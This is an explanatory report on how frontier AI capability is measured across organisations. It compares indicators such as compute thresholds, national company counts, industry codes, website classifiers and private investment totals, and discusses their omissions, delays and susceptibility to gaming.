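# Measuring which organisations hold frontier AI capability

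## Frontier AI capability and the organisations that hold it

Frontier AI capability is the ability to build general-purpose AI models that match or approach the best in existence. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so governments, investors and researchers rely on indicators such as the number of AI companies in a country, the money invested in them, the chips they hold and their models' test scores.

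Different indicators can point to very different sets of organisations. For the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), a consortium led by the research firm Perspective Economics counted 5,862 AI companies in the United Kingdom, 70% of them with fewer than ten employees. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates the computing power behind the most capable models, covers five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX).

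Both numbers are defensible. The UK consortium wanted to measure an economic sector, including its jobs and revenue, so it counted firms that sell AI products as a sideline. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, wanted to identify the most advanced organisations and began with the American ones that had the most computing power. Four of Epoch's five organisations have staff in Britain and appear in the UK study. But a company count gives Google DeepMind the same weight as a start-up with three employees.

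### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any model has reached at the time. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models, whether or not it owns the computers it uses. There is no agreed way to decide how close to the highest capability a model must be, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes in a survey of the definitions in use. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies adopted at the Seoul summit in 2024, refer to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

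*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if it trails the best ones by at most 12 months across many different benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar rule. Its members ask whether a model beats every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Such rules give odd results when the pace of progress changes. If progress slows, last year's best model is nearly as good as this year's, so few models qualify.

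A year is also a generous margin. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. Under a one-year rule, the frontier therefore includes developers missing from the list of five. Epoch AI regards the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers in principle, and attributes their absence to its greater familiarity with the American industry.

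Lawmakers have mostly preferred a number that they can check, such as the amount of compute used in training. Compute is the computing power that developers use to research, train and run AI models, and for a training run it is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026*. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators raised that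 figure from $100 million to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A threshold negotiated in this way determines which developers a law burdens, but it is poor evidence of which developers have the most capable AI.

Brundage and colleagues concede that such proxies are easier to administer than a direct test of capability, and more predictable for companies. But they think the early reliance on compute for pre-training, the first stage of training, shows how a proxy can go wrong, because of how developers now make models.

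### How developers make one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, images and other data, from which it learns patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. The most important post-training technique here is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human judgements or on answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming.

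Release comes last. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, sell access to it over the internet, or publish its parameters, which makes it open-weight. In every case, someone has to run the model. Running a trained model to answer users or do work is called inference, and it uses compute, as training does. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use a lot of compute for inference.

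Reinforcement learning and inference have grown in importance relative to pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index, which estimates one number per model from many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. If a developer can make a model markedly better after pre-training, the pre-training FLOP count misses a growing part of what makes the model good.

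Being able to carry out one training run is also not enough to produce frontier models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses evidence that became public when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market. The run that produces a named model comes at the end of a long exploration, and most of the research compute goes on the earlier experiments. A company that could pay only for the final run would probably not know which run to do.

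### Six roles that "having AI" runs together

An organisation can be said to have AI capability because it trains models, owns chips, rents chips, hosts models for customers, supplies chips or uses models. One organisation may fill several of these roles, but often different organisations fill them.

Anthropic trains the Claude models but owns very little of the hardware, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out, and rents chips instead. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), much of its compute at the end of 2025 was in Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana filled with Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which together matched the peak speed of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. Anthropic also rents TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and the chip company Broadcom ships. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Broadcom's TPU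 shipments for the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Hyperscalers (very large data-centre companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on their own servers and sell access to them. Epoch AI estimates that including this hosted inference would raise Anthropic's compute by roughly a quarter, and OpenAI's by a similar amount. Whether it should count is debatable, since OpenAI shares in the revenue but does not control the machines. A business that runs its customer-service chatbot on Claude uses frontier capability that it neither built nor hosts.

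Counting AI chips by owner credits Amazon, Google and SpaceX with chips that serve Anthropic. It also overstates the computing power available to Google DeepMind, which cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states.

The boundary of the training role is also unclear. Brundage and colleagues count companies as developers if they train models from scratch or significantly extend an existing frontier model, by training it further or adding major features such as tool use. They exclude companies that only deploy or integrate what others have built. Most firms in a national AI sector are probably closer to the excluded group, but the UK government's researchers, who tried to leave out mere adopters, report that it has become increasingly hard to distinguish using other people's AI from building products on top of it.

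### Three questions an indicator might answer

Which role matters depends on the question, such as who leads in AI now, who could lead in one to three years, or who can influence how advanced AI is built and released.

The current leaders are the organisations that have trained the best models, so model performance is the natural evidence of leadership. Compute is a much weaker guide. Epoch AI describes the five developers it covers as probably the most compute-rich in the world, "though not necessarily the leaders in model quality".

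Resources matter more for judging who could lead soon, provided that they are free for the purpose. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented in total, and was still spending heavily to catch up. But it used many of its chips to choose advertisements and posts for its social networks. Meta's holdings were real evidence that it might join the leaders, but almost no evidence that it had already done so.

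Influence is the broadest of the three, and an organisation can have it without any prospect of leading. A data-centre owner decides whose training runs get space. A government can set conditions on release. A developer some months behind the leader can publish its model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model, so publishing one may affect what the public can do with AI more than anything the leader does that month. An indicator that ranks only the top few models would miss all of these forms of influence.

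### Inputs and outputs

Indicators also differ in whether they measure inputs (money, chips and people) or outputs (released models and their scores). Inputs tend to move first because a developer has to raise money, buy or rent chips, wait for them to be installed, and then experiment, train, refine and test before it can release a model that outsiders can score. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation alone took it about three months, though by the end of that year it was down to weeks.

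Private investment is an early signal of AI capability, but the two are only loosely connected. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey, reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. Some of this mismatch arises because private investment leaves out the Chinese government's investment funds. Some of it is surely real, because money can go to firms that never train a model, and followers can spend less by learning from leaders.

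Outputs are a more direct measure of capability, but they can become public late or not at all. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and outsiders know little about such systems.

### Four tests for any indicator

Any indicator of frontier capability should be judged by whether it tracks capability, which organisations it leaves out, how late it arrives, and whether an organisation can game it.

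Even a test score only partly reflects capability. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, essentially writes a score as *Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*. Here *θ* is the model's underlying ability (its capability), *h* is the version of the benchmark, *p* is how the tester prompts the model or equips it with tools, *r* is the compute the tester allows it, *j* is the judge or scoring procedure, and *ε* is error. A tester who raises *r* may get a higher *Y* from the same model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also argues that no existing measure is an interval scale, on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement. If Lewis is right, indicators may still rank developers correctly, but it is unclear how large a difference in capability a gap of 2.7% represents.

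The worst omissions are those that follow a pattern. Costa's audit covers a sample of 62 AI systems. Of these, 27 are closed, and 19 of the closed systems have no public estimate of training compute, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have an estimate, but none has a result on the best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR produces. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a METR result. Anyone who tries to relate compute to capability from public data is therefore working mostly with older models, and the gaps result from what companies choose to disclose. Lynch adds that the most capable models often come with the least information.

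Publication delays matter more in AI than in most industries. The UK count for 2024 came out in September 2025, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* series now runs to 2025. Specialists were hardly quicker, as Epoch AI published its compute estimates for the end of 2025 in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate an eight-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about two and a half.

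An indicator is easiest to game when it depends on what a company calls itself. In October 2026, *3,183 'AI' companies registered in UK in first nine months of 2026* (Ingham, 2026) reported that 250 firms had also rebranded. The UK study's researchers had already tightened their criteria because references to AI had spread so widely through company websites and marketing. Test scores can be gamed more subtly, since a model that has seen the questions in training will score higher than its ability warrants. A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Data centres are much harder to fake than names, but outsiders still depend on what the owners and tenants choose to reveal. OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have published its capacity over several years. Epoch AI has to estimate capacity for the other four from financial filings, analysts' estimates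 and its own study of the buildings.

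## Industry codes and counts of AI companies

The official business register seems like a natural place to start counting AI companies, because every company on it has an industry code.

### The code a company gives itself

A British company chooses its own Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) code, a number for its main line of business, when it registers. Statisticians use the same system to divide the economy into industries. In *Why the long overdue update to SIC codes won’t solve its challenges*, The Data City points out that companies have no incentive to change their code when they move into a new market. It also found 43 companies that say they grow rice, although Britain's climate is unsuitable for the crop. The Data City sells a competing classification, so it benefits from such examples, but they are plausible. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) maintains the codes but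 no longer helps individual companies choose one (ONS, 2026).

The edition in use, the ONS's *UK Standard Industrial Classification of Economic Activities 2007 (SIC 2007)*, has no code for AI, so an AI company has to choose a code for a related activity. Google's search engine fits "web portals" (63.12), but its advertising and cloud computing businesses fit other codes. OpenAI could call itself a software developer (62.01) or a research company (72.19), and either would be accurate. A chip designer such as Nvidia, which pays other companies to make its chips, is harder to place. It might choose engineering (71.12), electronic components (26.11) or wholesale trade, because the classification of manufacturers without factories depends partly on who owns the materials.

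Each of these codes also covers thousands of businesses that have nothing to do with AI, so a search by code would either miss the AI companies or bring in much of the software industry. Statistics Netherlands' *AI-producing companies* identified 402 companies that make AI systems, by a method described below, and looked up their official industries. About 63% were in information and communication, 23% in specialist business services, 5% in manufacturing and 3% in trade.

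The 2026 edition of the ONS's *UK Standard Industrial Classification of Economic Activities* separates AI model development and general-purpose AI software from broader software categories, but only at the fifth digit, the most detailed level. The first four digits largely follow the European classification, and the UK Statistics Authority's *Summary of UK SIC26 GSS Consultation Proposals at the Class Level* (2026) allows departures from it only after substantial consultation, where users have a clear need that nothing else can meet. Other European countries may therefore have no matching category. The ONS finalised the new edition in April 2026 but does not expect to use it in the national accounts before 2031.

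Even then, a code will record only a company's main activity. Anthropic would fit the new category well, but Google would not as long as most of its revenue comes from advertising.

The United States, Canada and Mexico share a separate system, the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), and revise it every five years. The 2022 edition has no code specifically for AI either. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) gives January 2027 as the release date for the next Canadian version. The US Census Bureau plans to finish moving most of its economic programmes to the 2022 codes by the end of 2027, so even if the next revision included an AI code, most American statistics would probably take years to reflect it.

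Better industry codes will not remove all of this difficulty. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* treats AI as a general-purpose technology, produced and used by many industries, and states that statistics cannot yet isolate its effect. The ONS plans a separate account that will gather AI-related products from across the economy. Data centres, which house AI chips, have no industry code of their own.

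### Judging companies by what they say about themselves

Since the codes do not help, researchers turn to how companies describe themselves. The crudest method is to look for "AI" in company names. Ingham reports that 54 of every 10,000 new British companies had "AI" in their names in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 6 in the same period of 2019. The figures come from the law firm LegalVision, which also found that at least 722 existing companies had added "AI" to their names since late 2022. One of the firm's lawyers noted that it may be legal for a company to use the term even if it offers no AI services.

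Keyword searches capture more companies than industry codes do. For the first UK sector study, the *AI Sector Study* commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and published in 2023, researchers began with a list of 3,421 possible AI companies, drawn mostly from a web-reading system run by the company glass.ai. They agreed on 217 keywords and categories, partly in workshops with academics and industry, and used them to filter the list. According to the study's methodological appendix, 3,170 companies remained, about 93% of the original list.

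Both methods are vulnerable to AI washing, which means exaggerating how much AI a company or product uses. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in machine-learning models that helped to choose investments, but the regulator found that it did not have the capabilities it claimed. A keyword search of Delphia's marketing would probably have marked it as an AI company.

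Prosecutions are rare, so they are weak evidence of how often companies exaggerate their use of AI. The investment firm MMC Ventures came closer to measuring this for *The State of AI 2019*, when it examined 2,830 European start-ups known as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI mattered to what the company offered. Not all of these companies had exaggerated, because outside databases had given some of them the label. The finding also predates ChatGPT. Adding AI to a product is far easier now, so a similar study might find fewer companies with no AI and many more that make only minor use of it.

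### Why a website classifier needs human checkers

A more careful approach is to train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to tell AI companies from others. Statistics Netherlands first tried this in 2021 with the company InnovatieSpotter, but could not produce a reliable count. One reason was that the labelled examples used too broad a definition of an AI company, so the models never learned to separate AI companies from the rest.

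For the second attempt, the statisticians tightened the definition. An AI company's main activity had to be producing AI systems, and the reviewers asked whether the company would not exist, or would be substantially different, without it. They labelled 294 websites of AI companies and 2,436 others by hand. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and ran it on about 713,000 Dutch business websites. When they checked 200 of the flagged sites, only four belonged to AI companies.

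That sounds like a bad model, but a good one would also have struggled, because AI companies are so rare. Suppose that *A* of *N* websites belong to AI companies, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others. The share of flagged sites that really belong to AI companies is then

*A* / (*A* + *f*(*N* − *A*)).

With *N* at 713,000 and *A* at about 450, roughly the number of AI websites the project ended up with, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sites would flag more than 7,000 of them. Only about 6% of all flagged sites would be AI websites. For half of the flagged sites to be AI websites, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in every 1,600 ordinary sites.

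The statisticians therefore trained six more random forests on different mixtures of examples and kept only the sites that at least six of the seven models gave a high probability. This left 1,281 candidates, including more than 90% of the AI websites they already knew about. They reviewed every candidate by hand and kept 293. Together with the sites in the training set, these made up 450 websites belonging to 402 companies.

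Nearly 140 of the AI websites that staff had found by hand were missing from the original list of 713,000, and nobody knows how many other companies the models missed. Statistics Netherlands thinks the missing companies are probably small, because influential Dutch AI companies tend to belong to a national coalition or to have received certain grants, and it used both as sources.

In 2024 the UK study counted 3,292 companies whose main business was AI, about eight times the Dutch total, in a country with about four times as many people. Britain may well have more AI companies per head, but the Dutch definition was narrow and people checked each candidate, so it is hard to know how much of the gap would remain if both countries used the same method.

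The purpose of a list also affects its length. Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* (2025) counts more than 2,300 venture-backed British AI companies. That is less than half of the UK study's total, although the two counts appeared within months of each other.

### Judging companies by what they do

Another option is to ignore what companies say and look for evidence of AI work. Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky (2020) tested this in *Identifying AI-Related Companies*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They ranked the 164 companies known to have hired at least two recent graduates of top American PhD programmes in AI on four measures: the number of such hires, AI publications, papers at top AI conferences, and families of AI patents (groups of filings that cover the same invention).

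Companies ranked differently on patents and conference papers. IBM came first in patents, with 9,047 families, nearly twice as many as Google, but 30th in top conference papers.

| Company | PhD hires | AI publications | Top conference papers | AI patent families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Facebook | 2 | below 10 | 7 | 21 |
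| Amazon | 4 | below 10 | 8 | 30 |
| IBM | 7 | below 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Siemens | below 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepMind | 10 | below 10 | below 10 | below 10 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the lists measure different things. Arnold and colleagues suggest that conference papers indicate early-stage research, while patents indicate the ability to commercialise it. A trade official and a science official could reasonably use different lists.

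The count of conference papers covered nine conferences but left out four others for lack of data, including NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. This omission probably hurt DeepMind in particular. The patent count included applications that had not yet been granted, and the authors cite warnings that patent statistics can mislead.

In hindsight, the test was a poor guide to the frontier. OpenAI appears in none of the four top tens, although it had published its paper on GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT later descended, about two months earlier. Siemens was in three of them. All four measures favour size and a long record, so counting papers or patents would not have identified OpenAI, then a small company less than five years old, as the organisation about to lead the field. The test was only a proof of concept, and the main advice accompanying it was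 to begin with the policy question and choose the measure to suit it.

### How Britain got from 3,170 companies to 5,862

The UK study is the most developed attempt to turn such evidence into a national count. The researchers combined glass.ai's reading of company websites with commercial databases, and used language models to tag each company by what it offered. They classed companies as dedicated if they earned most of their revenue from their own AI products or services, and as diversified if they sold AI as part of a broader business. For each diversified company, they estimated from web data how many staff worked on AI, and attributed revenue to AI in proportion.

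| Year | All AI companies | Dedicated | Diversified | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,170 | 1,909 | 1,261 | £10.6 billion |
| 2023 | 3,713 | 2,204 | 1,509 | £14.2 billion |
| 2024 | 5,862 | 3,292 | 2,570 | £23.9 billion |

(The UK government prints 2,750 diversified companies for 2024 in one table, but the total and the breakdown by size both imply 2,570.)

The count rose by 543 in the first year and by 2,149 in the second. New start-ups can explain only part of the second rise. Registrations of companies on the list peaked at about 650 in 2023, so a full year at that rate would account for about 30% of the second rise. The 2024 figure will grow as the researchers find more companies registered that year, but it would have to grow enormously to account for the rest.

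At the same time, the share of listed companies with headquarters abroad also rose from about 9% to 16%, which adds around 600 companies. Another 165 large companies came into scope, including Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group. The researchers attribute this partly to new AI services and partly to companies mentioning AI more often when they describe their products. They also had better web data, which would turn up companies that earlier searches missed.

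The size figures fit the last explanation, better searching, quite well. The number of companies with fewer than ten employees nearly doubled, from 2,150 to 4,114, while the number with 10 to 49 employees fell from 1,047 to 896. If the sector had simply been booming, one would expect some of the smallest companies to have grown into the next size band. Better searching would produce this pattern because tiny companies are the easiest to overlook.

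The stricter 2024 criteria had the opposite effect, since the old ones would presumably have included even more companies. The researchers regard the headline figures as comparable between years, but only a recount of 2023 with the 2024 data and criteria would show how much of the 58% rise was actual growth.

The 2,116 companies that stayed on the list throughout are a better guide. A third of the companies counted in 2022 had dropped out by 2024. The companies that stayed increased their combined AI revenue from £9.2 billion to £15.4 billion. That £6.2 billion increase is a little under half of the total increase over the two years, and the rest is the net effect of companies joining and leaving the list. Even the £15.4 billion may include some relabelling, since the researchers acknowledge that companies now describe as AI some work that they used to call software development or data analytics.

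Later reports of the figure mostly omit these qualifications. Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies* quoted a minister's foreword as claiming that the AI sector had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022, but the foreword on the government's website does not include that claim. The article also dated the 85% rise to 2023–2025, although the two counts were for 2022 and 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of the House of Lords asked the government in January 2026 about an 85% increase between 2023 and 2025. The minister replied with the correct years and said that figures for 2025 were not yet available.

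### How many companies is 5,862?

A count gives every company equal weight, so even a perfect list would be a poor measure of strength. In 2024, the 320 large companies on the UK list earned 85% of the list's AI revenue, an average of about £64 million each. The 4,114 smallest earned 2%, an average of about £120,000 each.

Economists have a standard correction for this, the effective number of firms. If company *i* has a share *sᵢ* of the total, the effective number is

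*N*ₑ = 1 / Σ *sᵢ*².

Squaring the shares makes large companies count for much more than small ones. If *n* companies have equal shares, each share is 1/*n*, the squares add up to 1/*n*, and the effective number is *n*. The more unequal the shares, the further the effective number falls below the plain count of companies.

Take an industry of 1,000 companies in which five hold 16% each and the other 995 split the remaining 20% equally. The five contribute 5 × 0.16² = 0.128 to the sum of squared shares. The other 995 hold about 0.02% each, and the squares of their shares add up to only 0.00004. The effective number of companies is the inverse of the total, 1/0.12804, or about 7.8. If another 1,000 small companies joined and shared the same 20%, the company count would double, but the effective number would rise only from 7.810 to 7.811.

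The published UK figures are enough to set a ceiling on the effective number of companies, even though they don't include each company's revenue. If all the companies within each size band had equal revenue, the squared revenue shares would add up to about 0.0023, and the effective number would be about 440. Any inequality within the bands would lower it. The band of large companies includes Amazon and Google alongside much smaller businesses, so the true figure is probably well below 440.

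The effective number depends entirely on what the shares measure, and revenue is a poor measure of frontier capability. A consultancy that installs other companies' models can easily outsell a laboratory that is still developing its own. The UK figures also cover only activity in Britain, so they include the British operations of OpenAI and Anthropic but not the models those companies train elsewhere. Shares of computing power would be a better measure.

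Very few of the listed companies have much to do with frontier AI. The researchers tagged only about 60 of them (1%) with "frontier models" and 2% with "foundation model training". These figures are rough upper limits on the number of developers, since the tags also cover companies that only apply a technology.

### Where counts and codes are the right tool

Company counts are still useful to governments that want to know where jobs and start-ups are appearing, and for that purpose a long list that includes small companies is an advantage. The UK study estimates that 86,139 people worked in AI jobs at the listed companies in 2024, a third more than the year before. It also shows that London, the South East and the East of England had about 75% of the registered offices, but that the number of AI companies in Wales, the West Midlands and several other regions had at least doubled in two years.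 Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence* uses the regional counts in this way and discusses Britain's part in frontier AI as a separate question. Regional counts need some care because a company's registered office may be far from where its staff work.

Researchers can also use a list of AI companies to run surveys. In the 2024 study, 298 companies responded, and 53% said that access to equity investment had significantly affected their ability to meet their goals. That finding would be more useful to a minister deciding whether to support smaller AI companies than a ranking of the world's five largest laboratories.

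Industry codes also work well for studying who uses AI, and they need no AI category for this. A hospital that uses AI to read scans belongs under health care, which is where anyone studying the spread of AI through health care would look for it. The ONS asks businesses about their use of AI and can break the answers down by SIC code, as it did in *FOI reference* (2026), its reply to a freedom of information request.

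The ONS withheld some figures from that reply because the law forbids it to publish statistics that would identify an individual business. For the same reason, it may have to withhold the most interesting figures for the new AI model development code if only a few British companies use the code, or if one of them accounts for most of the activity.

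## Investment totals

Adding up investment avoids one problem with counting companies, which is that a start-up that raises $2 million counts as much as a developer that raises $40 billion. The most widely quoted totals come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that investors put $285.9 billion into privately held AI companies in the United States in 2025, $12.4 billion into those in China and $5.9 billion into those in Britain. The 23-to-1 ratio between American and Chinese private investment comes from these figures. The report also counts 1,953 companies that received new funding that year in the United States, 172 in Britain and 161 in China.

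Such figures are a reasonable guide to where start-ups can raise money. They are much weaker evidence of who trains frontier models.

### From announcement to total

Stanford HAI gets its investment data from the company Quid and describes the method in an appendix. According to the appendix, Quid takes deals from the commercial database Capital IQ and fills gaps from another, Crunchbase. It searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and keeps companies that have received more than $1.5 million in roughly the past ten years. Each investment counts towards the year of the deal and the country where the company has its headquarters, so the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2025 would count towards the United States total for 2025.

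Calculating an investment total involves a choice at every step, and even the size of a single round can be uncertain. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek was raising money in October 2026, Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, found reports of at least $12 billion, up to $15 billion and about 100 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the round at nearly $16 billion.

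The AI label is as unreliable in investment totals as it is in company counts, and how one company is labelled can change a total by billions of dollars. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) lists a $16 billion round for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, among the quarter's largest AI deals. That round alone is larger than China's total for 2025.

Under the headquarters rule, the American figure measures money going into American companies, wherever it comes from. The Japanese investor SoftBank put $30 billion into OpenAI's $122 billion round in early 2026, according to Doolpa's *Q1 2026 Shatters All Venture Capital Records* (2026), and the rule counts SoftBank's money as American investment.

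Some companies never publish how much they raised. Of the 5,505 private deals that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 324 have no known amount. These evidently count as zero in the worldwide total of $344.7 billion, because dividing that total by the other 5,181 deals gives $66.5 million, the same average that the survey reports. Georgetown's CSET instead estimates missing amounts from comparable deals. It does this for about 40% of deals, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which publishes the CSET figures. CSET also leaves out loans, whereas Quid's definition of a private placement covers both debt and shares. Our World in Data warns that the latest CSET figures usually rise later because the databases keep finding more deals.

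Stanford HAI's private total covers venture capital and similar deals. Its corporate total, $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, adds acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes and public share offerings. Despite its name, the corporate total leaves out what corporations spend on their own AI work. It also includes $214.4 billion of acquisitions, which pay a company's previous owners and buy no chips. A developer that raises $10 billion and uses $2 billion of it to buy a start-up adds $12 billion to the corporate total.

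### Company profits and Chinese state funds

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are two of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, but they add nothing to the private investment total because they do not hold funding rounds. Their parent companies can pay for AI from profits. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and similar American companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. That is more than all private investment in AI companies worldwide.

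Chinese state money is the other large omission. Government guidance funds are investment funds that central or local authorities set up to earn a return and to develop industries they favour. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2025. US private investment over that period was 5.7 times as large, and adding the guidance funds to China's total would cut the ratio to about 2.4 to 1. This sum is crude because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both figures.

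The estimate draws on *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that government funds spread their money more widely across China than private funds did, and chose firms that looked weaker beforehand but then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. SCCEI's summary of the research, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, adds that 71% of the AI firms with both kinds of money received the government's first. Guidance funds therefore belong in a comparison of national effort. But a fund that spreads its money widely is probably backing many firms with no prospect of training a frontier model, so including it would not make the total a better measure of frontier capability.

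The state has since become even more important. Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, cites a data provider's estimate that state-affiliated investors accounted for more than 90% of committed capital in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. "Private" investment in China is therefore hard to separate from state investment.

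Outsiders often cannot see where the Chinese state's money goes. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an official at China's industry ministry said the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had already invested in good projects, but did not name them or give amounts. Company records do show that the fund holds a stake of about 0.28% in DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

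### Slow payments and circular ones

Some of the largest sums in the news are plans for future spending. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a project to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. Counting the full $500 billion in 2025 would add nearly as much as that year's corporate total. Spread evenly over five years, the plan comes to between $20 billion and $100 billion a year.

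In September 2025 OpenAI also signed a $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle. The contract runs for five years from 2027 and averages $60 billion a year. Oracle's capacity is for Stargate, so adding the contract to Stargate's headline figure would count some of the same data centres twice. Neither is a funding round, so they don't belong in a private investment total.

Other money returns to the investors as revenue. Amazon and Nvidia supplied $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to Doolpa, and both make money by selling to AI developers. Amazon and Google likewise both invest in Anthropic and supply it. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) reports that cloud companies now tie their investments to long cloud contracts.

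Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $7 billion of it renting the investor's servers. The funding total rises by $10 billion, and the developer's compute spending and the cloud company's revenue each rise by $7 billion. Adding these figures together counts the $7 billion three times. The investment is real, since the developer gets to use the servers, but the developer can spend only $3 billion of it freely. It may also have accepted a higher price for the servers in return for a higher price for its shares. The investment may therefore buy less computing power than $10 billion in cash from a pension fund.

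### When a national total describes four companies

Only 28 of the 5,505 private deals in 2025 exceeded $1 billion, while at least 81% were below $50 million. Funding was even more concentrated in early 2026. KPMG put American venture capital investment across all industries at $267.2 billion in the first quarter. OpenAI raised $122 billion of this, Anthropic $30.6 billion, SpaceXAI $20 billion and Waymo $16 billion, together 71% of the total. The effective number of companies, calculated from shares of funding instead of shares of revenue, is at most 4.3.

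That concentration makes the totals volatile. *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026) reports that, by KPMG's count, worldwide venture capital fell from $330.9 billion in the first quarter to $170.9 billion in the third. The third quarter had no round on the scale of OpenAI's, but Huxiu, citing Crunchbase, reports that it had a record 27 rounds of at least $1 billion, so the fall need not mean a loss of confidence.

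China's total is even more sensitive to a single company. DeepSeek's October 2026 round was worth at least $12 billion by the lowest reported figure, about as much as all private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025.

### Billions without a frontier model

Investors often fund a frontier model long before it exists. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded, raised $2 billion in its first funding round in July 2025, before it had released a product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months of starting, and its founders said they would not sell anything until they had built a superintelligence. The company raised another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu.

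Neither company was among the five developers in Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates. Their models may still be good, especially since a company that plans no products may keep good models private. But their funding was added to the totals as soon as they raised it, and each dollar counted the same as one raised by OpenAI.

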